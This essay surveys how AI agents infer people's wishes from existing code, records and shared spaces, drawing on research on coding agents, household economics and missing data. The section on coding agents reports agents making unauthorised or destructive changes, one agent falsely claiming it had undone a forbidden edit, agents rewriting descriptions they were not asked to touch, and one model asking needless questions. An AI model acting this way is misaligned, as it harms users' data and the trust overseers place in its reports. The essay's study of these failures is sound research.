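Stronger agents can pick up a convention without a folder of notes. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to a small web application. In each case, two ways of writing the feature worked equally well. For example, the application could send a task's ID as a number or as text. With no existing examples, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing examples used the other option, the agents chose that one instead, also in 359 of 360 runs.

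The prompt asked the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, without saying what they were. The result therefore shows that agents can find a convention when they look for one, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would look without being asked.

Some examples also influenced the agents far more than others. Suppose an agent was adding a feature for tasks to an application that had similar code for projects. If only the three task files used the less usual option, the agents adopted it 96% of the time. If only the three project files used it, they adopted it 4% of the time. In one case, the agent adopted the option in 11 of 15 runs when the single example was in the file that lists tasks, but never when there were two examples in other task files. RepoNorm counts how common a practice is, but these agents seem to have imitated whichever code most resembled what they were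 writing. Code written this way will fit in well with similar code but may miss a convention that the rest of the repository follows.

A written rule outweighed all of this. When Zhu and colleagues told two of the agents which option to use and said that this rule took priority over existing code, the agents complied and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs. Showing them a sample of the desired code without stating a priority worked in only 38 runs.

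That deference is useful when the rule is current. Many projects have an instruction file that agents read before they start, but people seldom update it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines projects where the file asks for one way of recording messages and every existing module uses another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically pointed out the conflict but followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI also rewrote existing modules to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over the file, the agents followed the code in about nine out of ten choices, and none rewrote existing modules.

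However, agents don't obey every written rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 changes that agents had made to real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 547 confirmed failures from users' reports. In one, a developer told an agent only to add new code and not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly said that it had undone the change. Such reports can't show how often this happens.

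### Breaking changes

A breaking change alters something that other code may rely on, for instance by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for breaking changes in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. They studied 7,191 pull requests from agents and 1,402 from people, all to real Python projects. They found at least one potential break in 3.45% of the file changes that agents made and 7.40% of those that people made, though agents had the higher rate for some kinds of work.

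| Kind of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and chores are routine upkeep. In refactoring especially, the instruction specifies almost nothing about the result except that everything should still work, so an agent has to find out for itself what "everything" includes. Agents also broke more than people did when trying to make code faster, another task that is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

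*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent moving an old business system to newer technology. The agent carried over the rules that the old program stated as explicit checks but missed some that depended on settings. One of the missed rules stopped users from deleting certain codes. The system loaded part of the list of protected codes from its database each time it started, so nobody could have identified those codes from the program's text alone.

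The comparison of pull requests is a weak measure of harm. Ferdous and colleagues used a program that looks for 17 patterns in the text of the code before and after a change. Two of them checked a sample of 94 detections and judged about 95% correct, but this confirms only that the patterns were present. The program does not check whether anyone used the altered function, and the people most likely to be harmed are a library's outside users, whose code is usually stored elsewhere. It also counts a maintainer's deliberate removal of an old function the same way as an agent's accidental renaming of one. People may break more overall because they have the authority to make such decisions, or because they take on larger jobs. The program also misses cases where a function keeps its name and inputs but starts returning different results.

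### Changes to office records

Email, calendars and support tickets have no equivalent of a code library's tests, so SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, specifies which changes each request permits. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall, including 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests and 8.4% of the rest. A typical ambiguous request asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they often picked one of the emails and forwarded it.

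Models were much more likely to act on an ambiguous request without asking when it concerned connected records. They did so in 11% of ambiguous runs when the item was fairly isolated, but in 76% when it belonged to an email thread, a series of meetings or a group of linked tickets. This is a bad sign for shared systems, where most items are connected to others.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, 5.5%. It also asked the most unnecessary questions, asking instead of acting in 17% of the tasks where the request was clear, so its low rate comes partly from a general tendency not to act.

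People don't entirely agree on what a short request permits. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible changes. A majority gave a clear answer on 78, matching the benchmark's answer on 72 of them, and there was no clear majority on the other 28. Under a more permissive standard that counts only changes visible to outsiders as violations, the overall violation rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

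Newer and stronger models make similar mistakes. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to ordinary coding tasks so that an agent might do damage while completing them. In one task, the user wants a script that appends the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, so there was nothing left to add. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage the researchers were looking for.

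Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker models had already done damage, so the 37% does not describe everyday use. Human reviewers also found faults in 4 of the 25 tasks they checked. The study does show that more capable models often make the same mistakes. In the example, the agent had evidence that somebody might want the file, since somebody had written it and the user had not asked for it to change. The agent ignored that evidence and satisfied the request in the easiest way.

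### Code that nobody wants

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and preserve things that are there by accident. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, argues that coding agents follow Chesterton's rule against removing a fence before knowing why it was put up too faithfully. They assume all existing code is there for a reason, but rarely know the reason because they have no memory of earlier sessions. When a developer replaces a feature added only yesterday, the agent may write extra code to keep supporting the old version, and each later agent then works around that code as well. The post offers no data, and its author notes that large organisations with high staff turnover have the same problem, though agents create it faster.

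In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into the current versions, and kept 200 cases in which this made tests fail. This is a good use of revealed preference, because the developers' decision to delete the code is strong evidence that they did not want it.

When told to clean up the old code, GPT-6 Astra deleted 76% of the unwanted lines on average, but it got every test to pass in only 23% of the tasks. The other six models did worse. Yuan and colleagues then told three of those models to repair the program, without mentioning old code. The share of unwanted lines that GPT-6.1 Sol deleted fell from 69% to 37%, and the shares for the other two fell by similar amounts. The number of failing tests that the models got to pass changed much less, so they often got parts of the program to work but left most of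 the unwanted code in place.

It is debatable whether leaving the old code in place is a fault. Removing all of it meant deleting about 257 lines from 16 files in an average task, and a person who asks for a repair may not want an agent to do that unprompted. Under rules like SABench's, a deletion the user had not authorised would be a violation. The same restraint can therefore be judged correct in one benchmark and a failure in another. Whether the developer would want the old code removed depends on how likely it is to matter and how much trouble it will cause if it stays.

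The agents made both kinds of mistake, keeping obsolete code and deleting code that was still needed. In one project, a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and wrote a new method to go with it. In another, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote its own test to confirm that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's real tests failed. Among tasks where some tests passed at the start, about 15% of runs broke at least one of those tests. Telling the models which files contained old code helped GPT-6.1 Sol considerably and the others much less, so part of the difficulty is judging the code once an agent has found it.

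### Telling intention from accident

Yuan and colleagues removed the change history from the agents' copies and gave every file the same date. A developer with the usual records would have had an easier job, because comments, tests and history each help show whether somebody meant a piece of code to be there.

Of these, only comments commonly include a reason. Zhu and colleagues point out that code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why, so an agent can't tell a necessary precaution from a matter of taste. An agent that reads tiktoken's comment about malformed characters can work out that new code needs the repair too. It could also tell when the repair had become pointless, for instance if the underlying software began handling those characters correctly. But a comment, like an instruction file, can remain long after it has stopped being true.

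A test is good evidence that somebody cared about a behaviour, since few programmers would bother to test something they regarded as an accident. However, some tests merely record what the program did when they were written. A missing test is much weaker evidence that nobody cared. For example, Jinja has a written rule about its changelog, but an agent that ignored the rule still passed all 171 tests for its task.

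The history shows how many chances people had to remove something. Suppose a programmer who thought a line was useless would delete it 30% of the times she edited the code around it, and one who wanted the line would always keep it. If the line has survived ten such edits, the likelihood ratio in favour of somebody wanting it is about 35. If nobody has touched that part of the file since the line first appeared, the ratio is 1, even if that was ten years ago. Jinja's developers had one of these chances when they reorganised its filters. They had to handle the code that returns the "undefined" value, and they kept it.

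History can also show that what looks like widespread agreement is one person's decision. If a programmer pasted the same ten lines into six files on one afternoon, the six copies are hardly better evidence than a single one. RepoNorm checks for such shared origins. An old change can support a norm or cast doubt on it, but RepoNorm accepts a norm only if the current code supports it too.

### When agents wrote the code

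All of this reasoning assumes that people made the choices. If agents made the ten edits, and an agent would delete a useless line in only 2% of such edits, the likelihood ratio falls from 35 to about 1.2. The 2% is invented, but the results from RepoClean suggest that agents leave a lot of unwanted code in place unless asked to remove it. A line may therefore survive many edits by agents only because agents tend not to delete things.

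Agents can also create conventions that nobody chose. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents from two companies nearly always picked the same option when they had no example to follow, and nearly always followed the examples once there were some. So the first agent on a new project could set a pattern by default, and later agents could repeat it in every file. A program like RepoNorm would then find many examples of the pattern and no counterexamples. It could discount copies if the history showed where they came from, but it would have more trouble discounting matching choices that separate agents made because their training was similar.

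Agents may also alter comments. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a function's description and asked them to write the function. Three agents running on GPT-5, a model from 2025, altered the description without being asked in 31% to 59% of their runs. Claude Code, with a model from the same year, did so in 2%. An agent that rewrites a function's description changes the evidence that the next agent will rely on.

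Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how agents cope with their own earlier work. They assembled 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the later tasks in each sequence, an agent started once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. The agents ran on two small models and never saw the tests used for scoring.

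In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests for an earlier task. When agents continued from such code, only 1.9% of runs ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when they did the same tasks starting from the developers' code. Much of that gap is expected, because the agents had inherited faults that nobody had asked them to fix. But their success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 percentage points lower. In one sequence, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting a text into lines, then mistook it for the project's convention and reused it in the next task. It had solved that task correctly when it started from the developers' code.

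When an agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests, agents no longer did worse with their own code than with the developers'. They fully succeeded in 57% of runs with their own code and 54% with the developers'. This suggests that tests can stop one agent's errors from becoming precedents for the next. But an agent's code can pass every test and still contain choices that no person made or noticed, and a later agent that mistakes those choices for people's wishes will protect them.

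## Whose preferences does a state show when many people shaped it?

Even when people made every choice that shaped a system, one person seldom made them all. RLSP and Deep RLSP both assume that a single person shaped the system. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that in any realistic environment many people act at once and limit what the others can do. For example, a keyholder who would rather keep the chairs at the back of the storeroom may stack them by the door because the costume rail is in the way. Deep RLSP ignores such limits, and its designers expect that shared environments will need new algorithms.

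### Ten shelves

The drama group and the playgroup share ten shelves, and the drama group has five of them. An agent might conclude that everyone likes an even split, but perhaps nobody does. Suppose each group has an ideal number of shelves for the drama group to have, and the actual number is a weighted average of the two ideals:

shelves = w × (drama group's ideal) + (1 − w) × (playgroup's ideal)

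Here *w* is the drama group's share of the influence. Very different groups could have arrived at five shelves.

| Drama group's ideal | Playgroup's ideal | Drama group's influence (w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | any | 5 |

The formula has three unknowns and the agent sees only one number, so it can't separate what the groups wanted from how much influence they had, even if it observes the same split many times.

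The difference matters if the agent has to rearrange the shelves. Suppose each group's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from its ideal, and the agent wants the lowest total, counting the groups equally. With ideals of 8 and 2, the total is 18 at the present split and 20 if the agent moves one shelf in either direction, so it should leave the shelves alone. With ideals of 6 and 1, moving a shelf to the playgroup lowers the total from 17 to 13, so the agent should move it, even though the room looks the same as in the first case.

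### Padlocks that nobody wants

A weighted average lies somewhere between the groups' wishes, but people can also end up with something that all of them dislike. In the storeroom, each group padlocks its cabinet because the other group does. The table gives invented scores for each arrangement, with the drama group's score first.

| | Playgroup leaves its cabinet open | Playgroup locks its cabinet |
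|---|---|---|
| Drama group leaves its cabinet open | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Drama group locks its cabinet | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cabinets are open, the groups can borrow each other's scissors and tape. If only one is open, its owners lose things and get nothing in return. If both are locked, everything is safe but people waste time looking for keys.

Both groups would be better off without padlocks, but a group that removed only its own would lower its score from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Leaving both cabinets open is also a Nash equilibrium, and the groups may have ended up with padlocks because of a theft that everyone has forgotten.

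An agent that treated the padlocks as a revealed preference would conclude that both groups like them, and might fit one to a new cabinet. It could also do harm by removing only one padlock. If it removed both, the groups would probably leave them off, given these scores. But if a group scored 4 instead of 2 for locking its cabinet while the other group's stayed open, each group would lock its cabinet regardless of what the other did, and the padlocks would soon be back.

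### What economists can recover from a household

Economists met the same difficulty with families, because surveys usually record what a household buys and not who wanted it. For decades most of them treated the household as a single consumer. In articles of 1988 and 1992, Pierre-André Chiappori developed an alternative, the collective model, in which each member has their own preferences. It assumes only that the household's choices are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one member better off without making another worse off. For two members, A and B, the household then acts as if it maximised

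μ(A) × U(A) + μ(B) × U(B)

within its budget. Each U is one member's utility, and each μ measures that member's power. The model doesn't explain how the members reach a decision. Even a recent application, *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025), leaves the bargaining in a "black box".

*Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) points out that if the weights never change, nobody can tell such a household from a single person. Likewise, if the groups sharing a storeroom cooperated and their influence stayed constant, RLSP could at best recover the weighted sum of their rewards. If the drama group's weight were 0.8 and the playgroup's 0.2, an agent that adopted this sum would keep counting the drama group's wishes four times as heavily as the playgroup's.

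Economists try to separate wishes from power by looking for distribution factors, which are circumstances that affect how a household decides but change neither its members' preferences nor its total budget. Divorce law is one example, since it affects how well each spouse would do alone. Bourguignon and colleagues cite a study that used divorce law and the local ratio of men to women, and found that wives did less paid work and husbands did more where these conditions favoured women.

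In the storeroom, the distribution factor might be which group's member chairs the committee. Suppose the drama group has five shelves in most years but seven when its own member is chair. A weighted average can't lie outside the two ideals, so the drama group's ideal must be at least seven and the playgroup's at most five. This rules out ideals of 6 and 1, and it rules out both groups wanting five. Ideals of 8 and 2 still fit, with the drama group's influence rising from 0.5 to 0.83. But the argument fails if the drama group tends to chair the committee in years when it has a big production and needs more space.

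Two distribution factors, z₁ and z₂, allow a test of the model itself. Both can affect the outcome only by shifting the balance of power, so their relative effect has to be the same on everything the groups share:

(effect of z₁ on shelves) / (effect of z₂ on shelves) = (effect of z₁ on floor space) / (effect of z₂ on floor space)

If being chair affects how the shelves are split twice as much as paying most of the rent does, it should also have twice the effect on how the floor is split.

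Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the collective model on Canadian surveys of household spending. Apart from the effect of lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of paint should affect an individual consumer's purchases of timber as much as the same rise in the price of timber affects their purchases of paint. People living alone passed this test and couples failed it, which is good evidence against treating a couple as one person. Couples did satisfy the weaker conditions of the collective model.

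It is harder to recover what each member wants. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, find that even if an economist knows exactly how a group's purchases respond to every price, infinitely many combinations of preferences and power fit the data. However, if each member uses some good that no other member uses, the economist can almost always work out which members gain and which lose from a change. In the published version, *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009), it is enough that for each member there is some good they don't consume. Costumes and toys might meet this condition in the storeroom, because one group has no use for the costumes and the other has no use for the toys.

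Bourguignon and colleagues show that without goods of this kind, an economist can often still work out how the members' shares change, but not how large the shares are or which member gets which. Knowing that some circumstance favours a particular member would let the economist match the shares to the members.

These methods depend on variation, which an agent can't get from one day's photographs. It would need dated records of the room before and after changes in rent, space or the committee. The methods also suit small groups better than large ones. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024), which studies the combined demand of whole populations, repeats the view that economists can say little without strong assumptions, such as that everyone has the same preferences. An agent changing a river that thousands of people use would be closer to the case of a whole population.

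### Reading the room as a game

The collective model assumes Pareto efficiency, so it cannot describe the padlocks, which keep a room locked inefficiently. The model's tests may not reveal the problem either. Chiappori and Naidoo show in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that, in data on how spending varies with income and distribution factors, any pattern that members could produce by each pursuing their own interests also fits the collective model. Naidoo (2014) concludes that many published tests cannot detect inefficiency when it is present. A household that passes one of them may therefore not be cooperating.

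The alternative is to assume that people are playing a game and ask which preferences would make their behaviour an equilibrium. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, worked out when this is possible. The observer has to see what people do under every restriction on their options. For the padlocks, this includes days when the playgroup has lost its padlock and days when the drama group has lost its key and can't open its cabinet. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates Sprumont's two conditions:

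- **Persistence under contraction.** If people choose a combination of actions and then lose some other options, they still choose that combination. When only one person has a choice to make, that person's choices must also be consistent in the ordinary way.
- **Persistence under expansion.** If people choose the same combination under two different restrictions, they also choose it when each person has all the options from both.

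In the padlock example, the drama group and the playgroup each lock their cabinet when the other has no choice but to lock. By the second condition, both locking must then be among the outcomes when both groups are free to choose. The test also requires the observer to see every equilibrium. For the scores in the table, the groups would have to leave both cabinets open on some days and lock both on others, but a real room may stay in one equilibrium for years.

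Even a complete record of the groups' choices would not show whether they prefer a locked room or an open one, which is what the agent most needs to know, because neither group can choose between the two rooms by itself. If each group's score rises by 5 whenever the other group locks its cabinet, neither has a reason to behave differently, since neither controls the other's padlock. Both equilibria remain, but each group now gets 6 when both cabinets are locked and 3 when both are open, so both now prefer the locked room. An email proposing that everyone stop using padlocks would be better evidence of what a group prefers than any number of locked cabinets.

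Sprumont also proved that if two people's behaviour has a single outcome in every situation and is consistent with a Nash equilibrium, it is also consistent with efficient cooperation. For example, if two groups each lock their own cabinet whatever the other does, their behaviour doesn't show whether they like padlocks and agreed to use them, or dislike padlocks and are stuck with them.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning takes the same approach to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for the rewards under which the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. With one person, a program can judge a candidate reward by how close that person's behaviour comes to the best possible score. This doesn't work for several people, because equilibria of the same game can have different values, such as 1 and 3 for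 the padlocks. A program can instead use the Nash gap, which is how much someone could gain by changing only their own behaviour and is zero at both equilibria.

This method improves on RLSP, which models only one person, because it can explain the drama group's padlock as a response to the playgroup's. But it assumes that people have reached an equilibrium, which is doubtful for a playgroup that joined last month. It also needs a record of how each person behaves, and a photograph of two padlocks provides much less than that. Even better records would not show whether anyone likes the padlocks, because the trick of adding 5 works here too.

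### People who have got used to less

Unequal power can affect what people want as well as what they get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. A preference is adaptive in this sense when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, usually without noticing the change.

Amartya Sen argued that such adaptation makes satisfaction a poor measure of deprived people's well-being. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, even though widows were especially deprived. Martha Nussbaum went further in *Women and Human Development* (2000), arguing that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health, even for people who have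 learned not to want them.

Suppose the playgroup has kept its toys on one low shelf since before any of its present volunteers joined, and nobody has asked for more. The group may need only one shelf. It may want more but lack influence, in which case it would probably take more in a year when its own member chaired the committee. Or the volunteers may have stopped thinking of the other shelves as available to them. They might then take no more even when their own member was chair, at least at first, and a distribution factor such as who chairs the committee would reveal nothing.

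The usual reply is that overriding people's apparent acceptance is paternalistic, because an outsider who calls a preference adaptive claims to know better than the people who hold it. The philosopher Uma Narayan has argued that many women who follow restrictive customs are bargaining for the best terms they can get, and are not dupes or prisoners. The playgroup's volunteers may likewise have given up shelves in return for having the hall on Tuesday mornings. An agent can't tell a bargain from resignation by looking at a shelf, and it knows far less about the volunteers' lives than they do.

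Nussbaum argues that people should be given options without being made to use them. An agent could follow this advice by telling the playgroup that two shelves have become free, rather than moving the playgroup's toys onto them. That works if nobody else wants the shelves, but if the drama group wants them too, somebody has to decide how much the playgroup's silence should count.

Adaptation is less of a problem when an agent is only inferring what to leave alone. As with status quo bias, the volunteers may still mind losing the shelf they have.

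Chiappori and Meghir (2014), in *Intrahousehold Inequality*, warn that measures of inequality mislead when they ignore how households divide what they have. An agent that infers one set of wishes for a whole room similarly misses how the room is divided among its users. If it finds that "the users" are content with the shelves, it cannot tell that one group has nine of them.

### Rules that everyone keeps

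Having several people in a room can also make the inference easier. Shah and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of an inferred reward that stays the same across tasks, and a shared room supplies the different tasks this requires. Person *i*'s reward would have two parts:

θ(i) = θ(frame) + θ(task, i)

People's tasks differ, but everyone shares the frame, which covers what to leave alone. If the actors fetch costumes, the playgroup fetches chairs and the caretaker fetches a ladder, and all of them walk round a vase, then leaving the vase alone is probably part of the frame.

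Shah and colleagues left this for future work. One difficulty is that adding 2 to the frame's weight on a feature and subtracting 2 from every task's weight on it changes nobody's reward. The program therefore needs another assumption to separate the two, perhaps that each task concerns only a few features.

Roboticists have made more progress on the related problem of learning constraints, which are limits that people respect whatever they are trying to do. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding one constraint that people share across different tasks. Its method looks for shortcuts that would have suited the task and broken no known rule, but that the demonstrator did not take. Each of these shortcuts must break the unknown constraint, so comparing shortcuts from several tasks narrows down what the constraint is.

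*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses two competing programs. One searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within a proposed constraint. The other proposes the constraint that penalises the first program most, compared with the human demonstrators. With only one task, the constraint could forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, but adding tasks makes that less likely. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered the true constraint in some cases, when the researchers had limited the kinds of constraint it could consider.

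A more cautious method from 2024 treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this method can perform very poorly on new tasks. For example, an agent using it could not clear space in a storeroom where nobody has ever thrown anything away.

These methods also have trouble distinguishing a constraint from a lack of interest. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same behaviour. A caretaker who leaves the costumes alone may be following a rule against touching them or may have no use for them. The paper also predicts that if people behave clumsily, its method will find constraints that make the clumsiness look optimal.

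Looking for what everyone shares in a storeroom can mistake common practices for shared wishes, and it can miss wishes that only one group has. Every group uses padlocks, so padlocks look like part of the frame, although nobody wants them. A rule that the drama group imposed on everyone else would look shared too. Only the drama group cares about the order of the costumes, so the program would classify that wish as part of the group's task and leave it out. The agent could then muddle the costumes while respecting every shared rule. Many of the things people want kept matter to only one of them, so an agent would have to protect some individual wishes as well as the shared ones.

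### From several people's wishes to one decision

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose a broader procedure in which an AI system would identify which values matter in a particular setting, estimate how each person ranks them, and then combine the rankings. They doubt that observing behaviour is enough, because people's values are often implicit even to themselves. Questionnaires also fall short, because people give hypothetical answers that don't match what they do. They would therefore have the system observe what people choose, ask them why, and let them discuss the results with others. This is a research plan, with no experiments to show how well it works.

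Combining the estimates requires a moral choice that data cannot settle. Suppose the drama group wants eight shelves, while the playgroup and the caretaker each want it to have two. A rule that stays as close as possible to the majority gives the drama group two shelves. A rule that minimises the greatest distance from anyone's ideal gives it five, a number nobody wanted. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus may represent no individual, and suggest looking for several consensuses when people fall into distinct camps.

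The second rule is also easy to exploit. If the drama group says it wants ten shelves, the result rises from five to six, while the majority rule still gives two. An agent that infers wishes from the existing state would have a similar weakness, because a group that heard the agent was coming could spread its belongings over more shelves beforehand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms suited to each system's role, negotiated and agreed by the people with a stake in it, rather than add up people's preferences. The drama group and the playgroup may never agree about shelves, but they could probably agree that an agent should ask a group before moving its things. That norm would protect the sorted costumes without requiring anyone else to care about them. It would also let the groups say what they think of the padlocks. However, the agent could learn little about such agreements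 from the state of the room, and it would have to know whose things it would be moving before it could ask.

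## Does the inference hold for people whose choices are not observed?

The drama group and the playgroup have left some evidence in the storeroom of what they want, but the blood-donation clinic's staff have arranged nothing there. An agent can infer the staff's wishes from the room only if those wishes are somehow connected with what the keyholders did.

### A likelihood ratio of one

Write *s* for the state of the storeroom, *o* for what the keyholders want and *u* for what the clinic wants. The argument that the room is no evidence about the clinic has two premises:

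- The clinic's wishes did not affect the room, even through other people. For any given wishes of the keyholders, the room is equally likely to look as it does whatever the clinic wants, so P(s | o, u) = P(s | o).
- The keyholders' wishes are no guide to the clinic's, so P(u | o) = P(u).

Averaging over everything the keyholders might want then gives

P(s | u) = Σ P(s | o) P(o) = P(s).

The room is equally likely to look this way whether or not the clinic needs the screens. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and under Bayes' rule the agent's belief should not change. If the agent assigned a 10% probability to the clinic needing the screens before it opened the door, it should still assign 10% afterwards. This conclusion follows from a model, not from evidence about real storerooms, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the model's premises.

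Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, set out the general version. Some unknowns in a model affect the data and others don't. Once the first kind are fixed, the data leave beliefs about the second kind unchanged. But if the two kinds are related in advance, learning about the first also changes beliefs about the second. For the storeroom, keeping the first premise and dropping the second gives

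P(u | s) = Σ P(u | o) P(o | s).

Photographs can improve the agent's estimate of P(o | s), which concerns the keyholders, but the agent needs another source for P(u | o), which connects the keyholders with the clinic.

More photographs of the same room don't help, because two hypotheses about the clinic fit equally well. Each photograph therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of these multiply to 1. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates this kind of difficulty, an identification problem, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), enough data will settle a question among a finite list of hypotheses only if one of them fits the world better than all the others.

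A more capable agent would not learn more from the same photographs either. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue that only different data or further assumptions can solve a missing-data problem, and they see no sign that present AI systems will handle such problems better than people do. They may be too pessimistic about the search for different data, though, since a capable agent could think of places to look that the committee would not.

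An agent's prior should still include general knowledge, such as the fact that village halls often host blood-donation sessions. Florens and Simoni repeat the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that non-identification causes a Bayesian no real difficulty, because a proper prior always yields some posterior. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers who put a prior on missing answers commonly have little credible basis for choosing it. The agent does need some estimate to act. But if it studies the room for a week and then reports a 10% chance that the clinic needs the screens, that figure still comes entirely from its prior.

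A weight near zero from RLSP would not show whether nobody cares about a feature or the evidence doesn't bear on it. Shah and colleagues remark that in their room with a vase, the robot would see much the same final state whatever Alice thought of carpets. When the evidence doesn't bear on a feature, as with the far-away vase, the algorithm's prior keeps the weight near zero. The weight would also be near zero if the algorithm had excellent evidence that nobody cared. An agent that acts on the weights alone will treat the clinic's screens as worthless in both cases.

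### Missing answers

Survey researchers have the same problem whenever people don't reply. Dominitz and Manski report that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. If 2% of the people approached reply and half of those favour a candidate, support among everyone approached could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Suppose 60% of the people a clear-out would affect are keyholders, and 20% of the keyholders want the screens kept. The table shows what this implies for everyone affected.

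| Assumption about the people without keys | Share of everyone who want the screens kept |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% |
| They differ from keyholders by at most 10 percentage points | 16% to 24% |
| They want the screens exactly as often as keyholders do | 20% |

Interviewing the keyholders more carefully would make the 20% more accurate, but the range in the first row would stay 40 points wide because 40% of the people are missing. Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, and the statistician William Cochran gave up on using them for surveys in 1953 for that reason. The last row crudely assumes that answers are missing at random. Researchers usually make that assumption separately for each group of people with similar characteristics, such as age and income. Dominitz and Manski cite a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become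 stronger. They prefer something like the middle row, where an explicit limit on the difference, which readers can dispute, gives a usable range.

When a sample is biased, making it larger can make matters worse by giving people more confidence in the wrong answer. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and did not select people at random. Compared with official records, its estimates were too high by 37% on average, while those of a designed survey of about 2,700 people were too high by 14%. An agent that treats ten years of data on keyholders as a sample of everybody has the same problem as the larger survey.

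Unlike a pollster, who knows how many people didn't reply, the agent may not know how many outsiders use the hall. It can sometimes narrow down the possible number. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that in many models of this kind, what the data show about one quantity restricts the possible values of another. For example, if the hall had 52 weekend bookings last year and the keyholders made 50 of them, outsiders made the other two. The agent then knows that few outsiders booked weekends, though not what outsiders want.

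The people an agent can observe may be the ones the current arrangement suits. Imagine that 100 people try the hall's activities and the layout works for 70 of them. Of the other 30, 24 stop coming, perhaps because stacked chairs narrow the route for a wheelchair. The layout works for 92% of the 76 who remain, compared with 70% of everyone who tried the activities. As the chairs stay there longer, more of the dissatisfied people leave, and the remaining users look more satisfied.

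### Do unobserved people resemble observed ones?

A linking assumption lets us use evidence about observed people to infer what unobserved people want. It must deny one of the two premises. The most common kind denies the second by assuming that both groups want roughly the same things.

The inference is reasonable for parents who will join the playgroup next term. Like the current parents, they will arrive with small children and bags, so they will probably want the chairs near the door too. It is a poor assumption for blood donors. The keyholders never have to lie down in the hall with a sleeve rolled up, so their opinion of the screens doesn't come from needing them.

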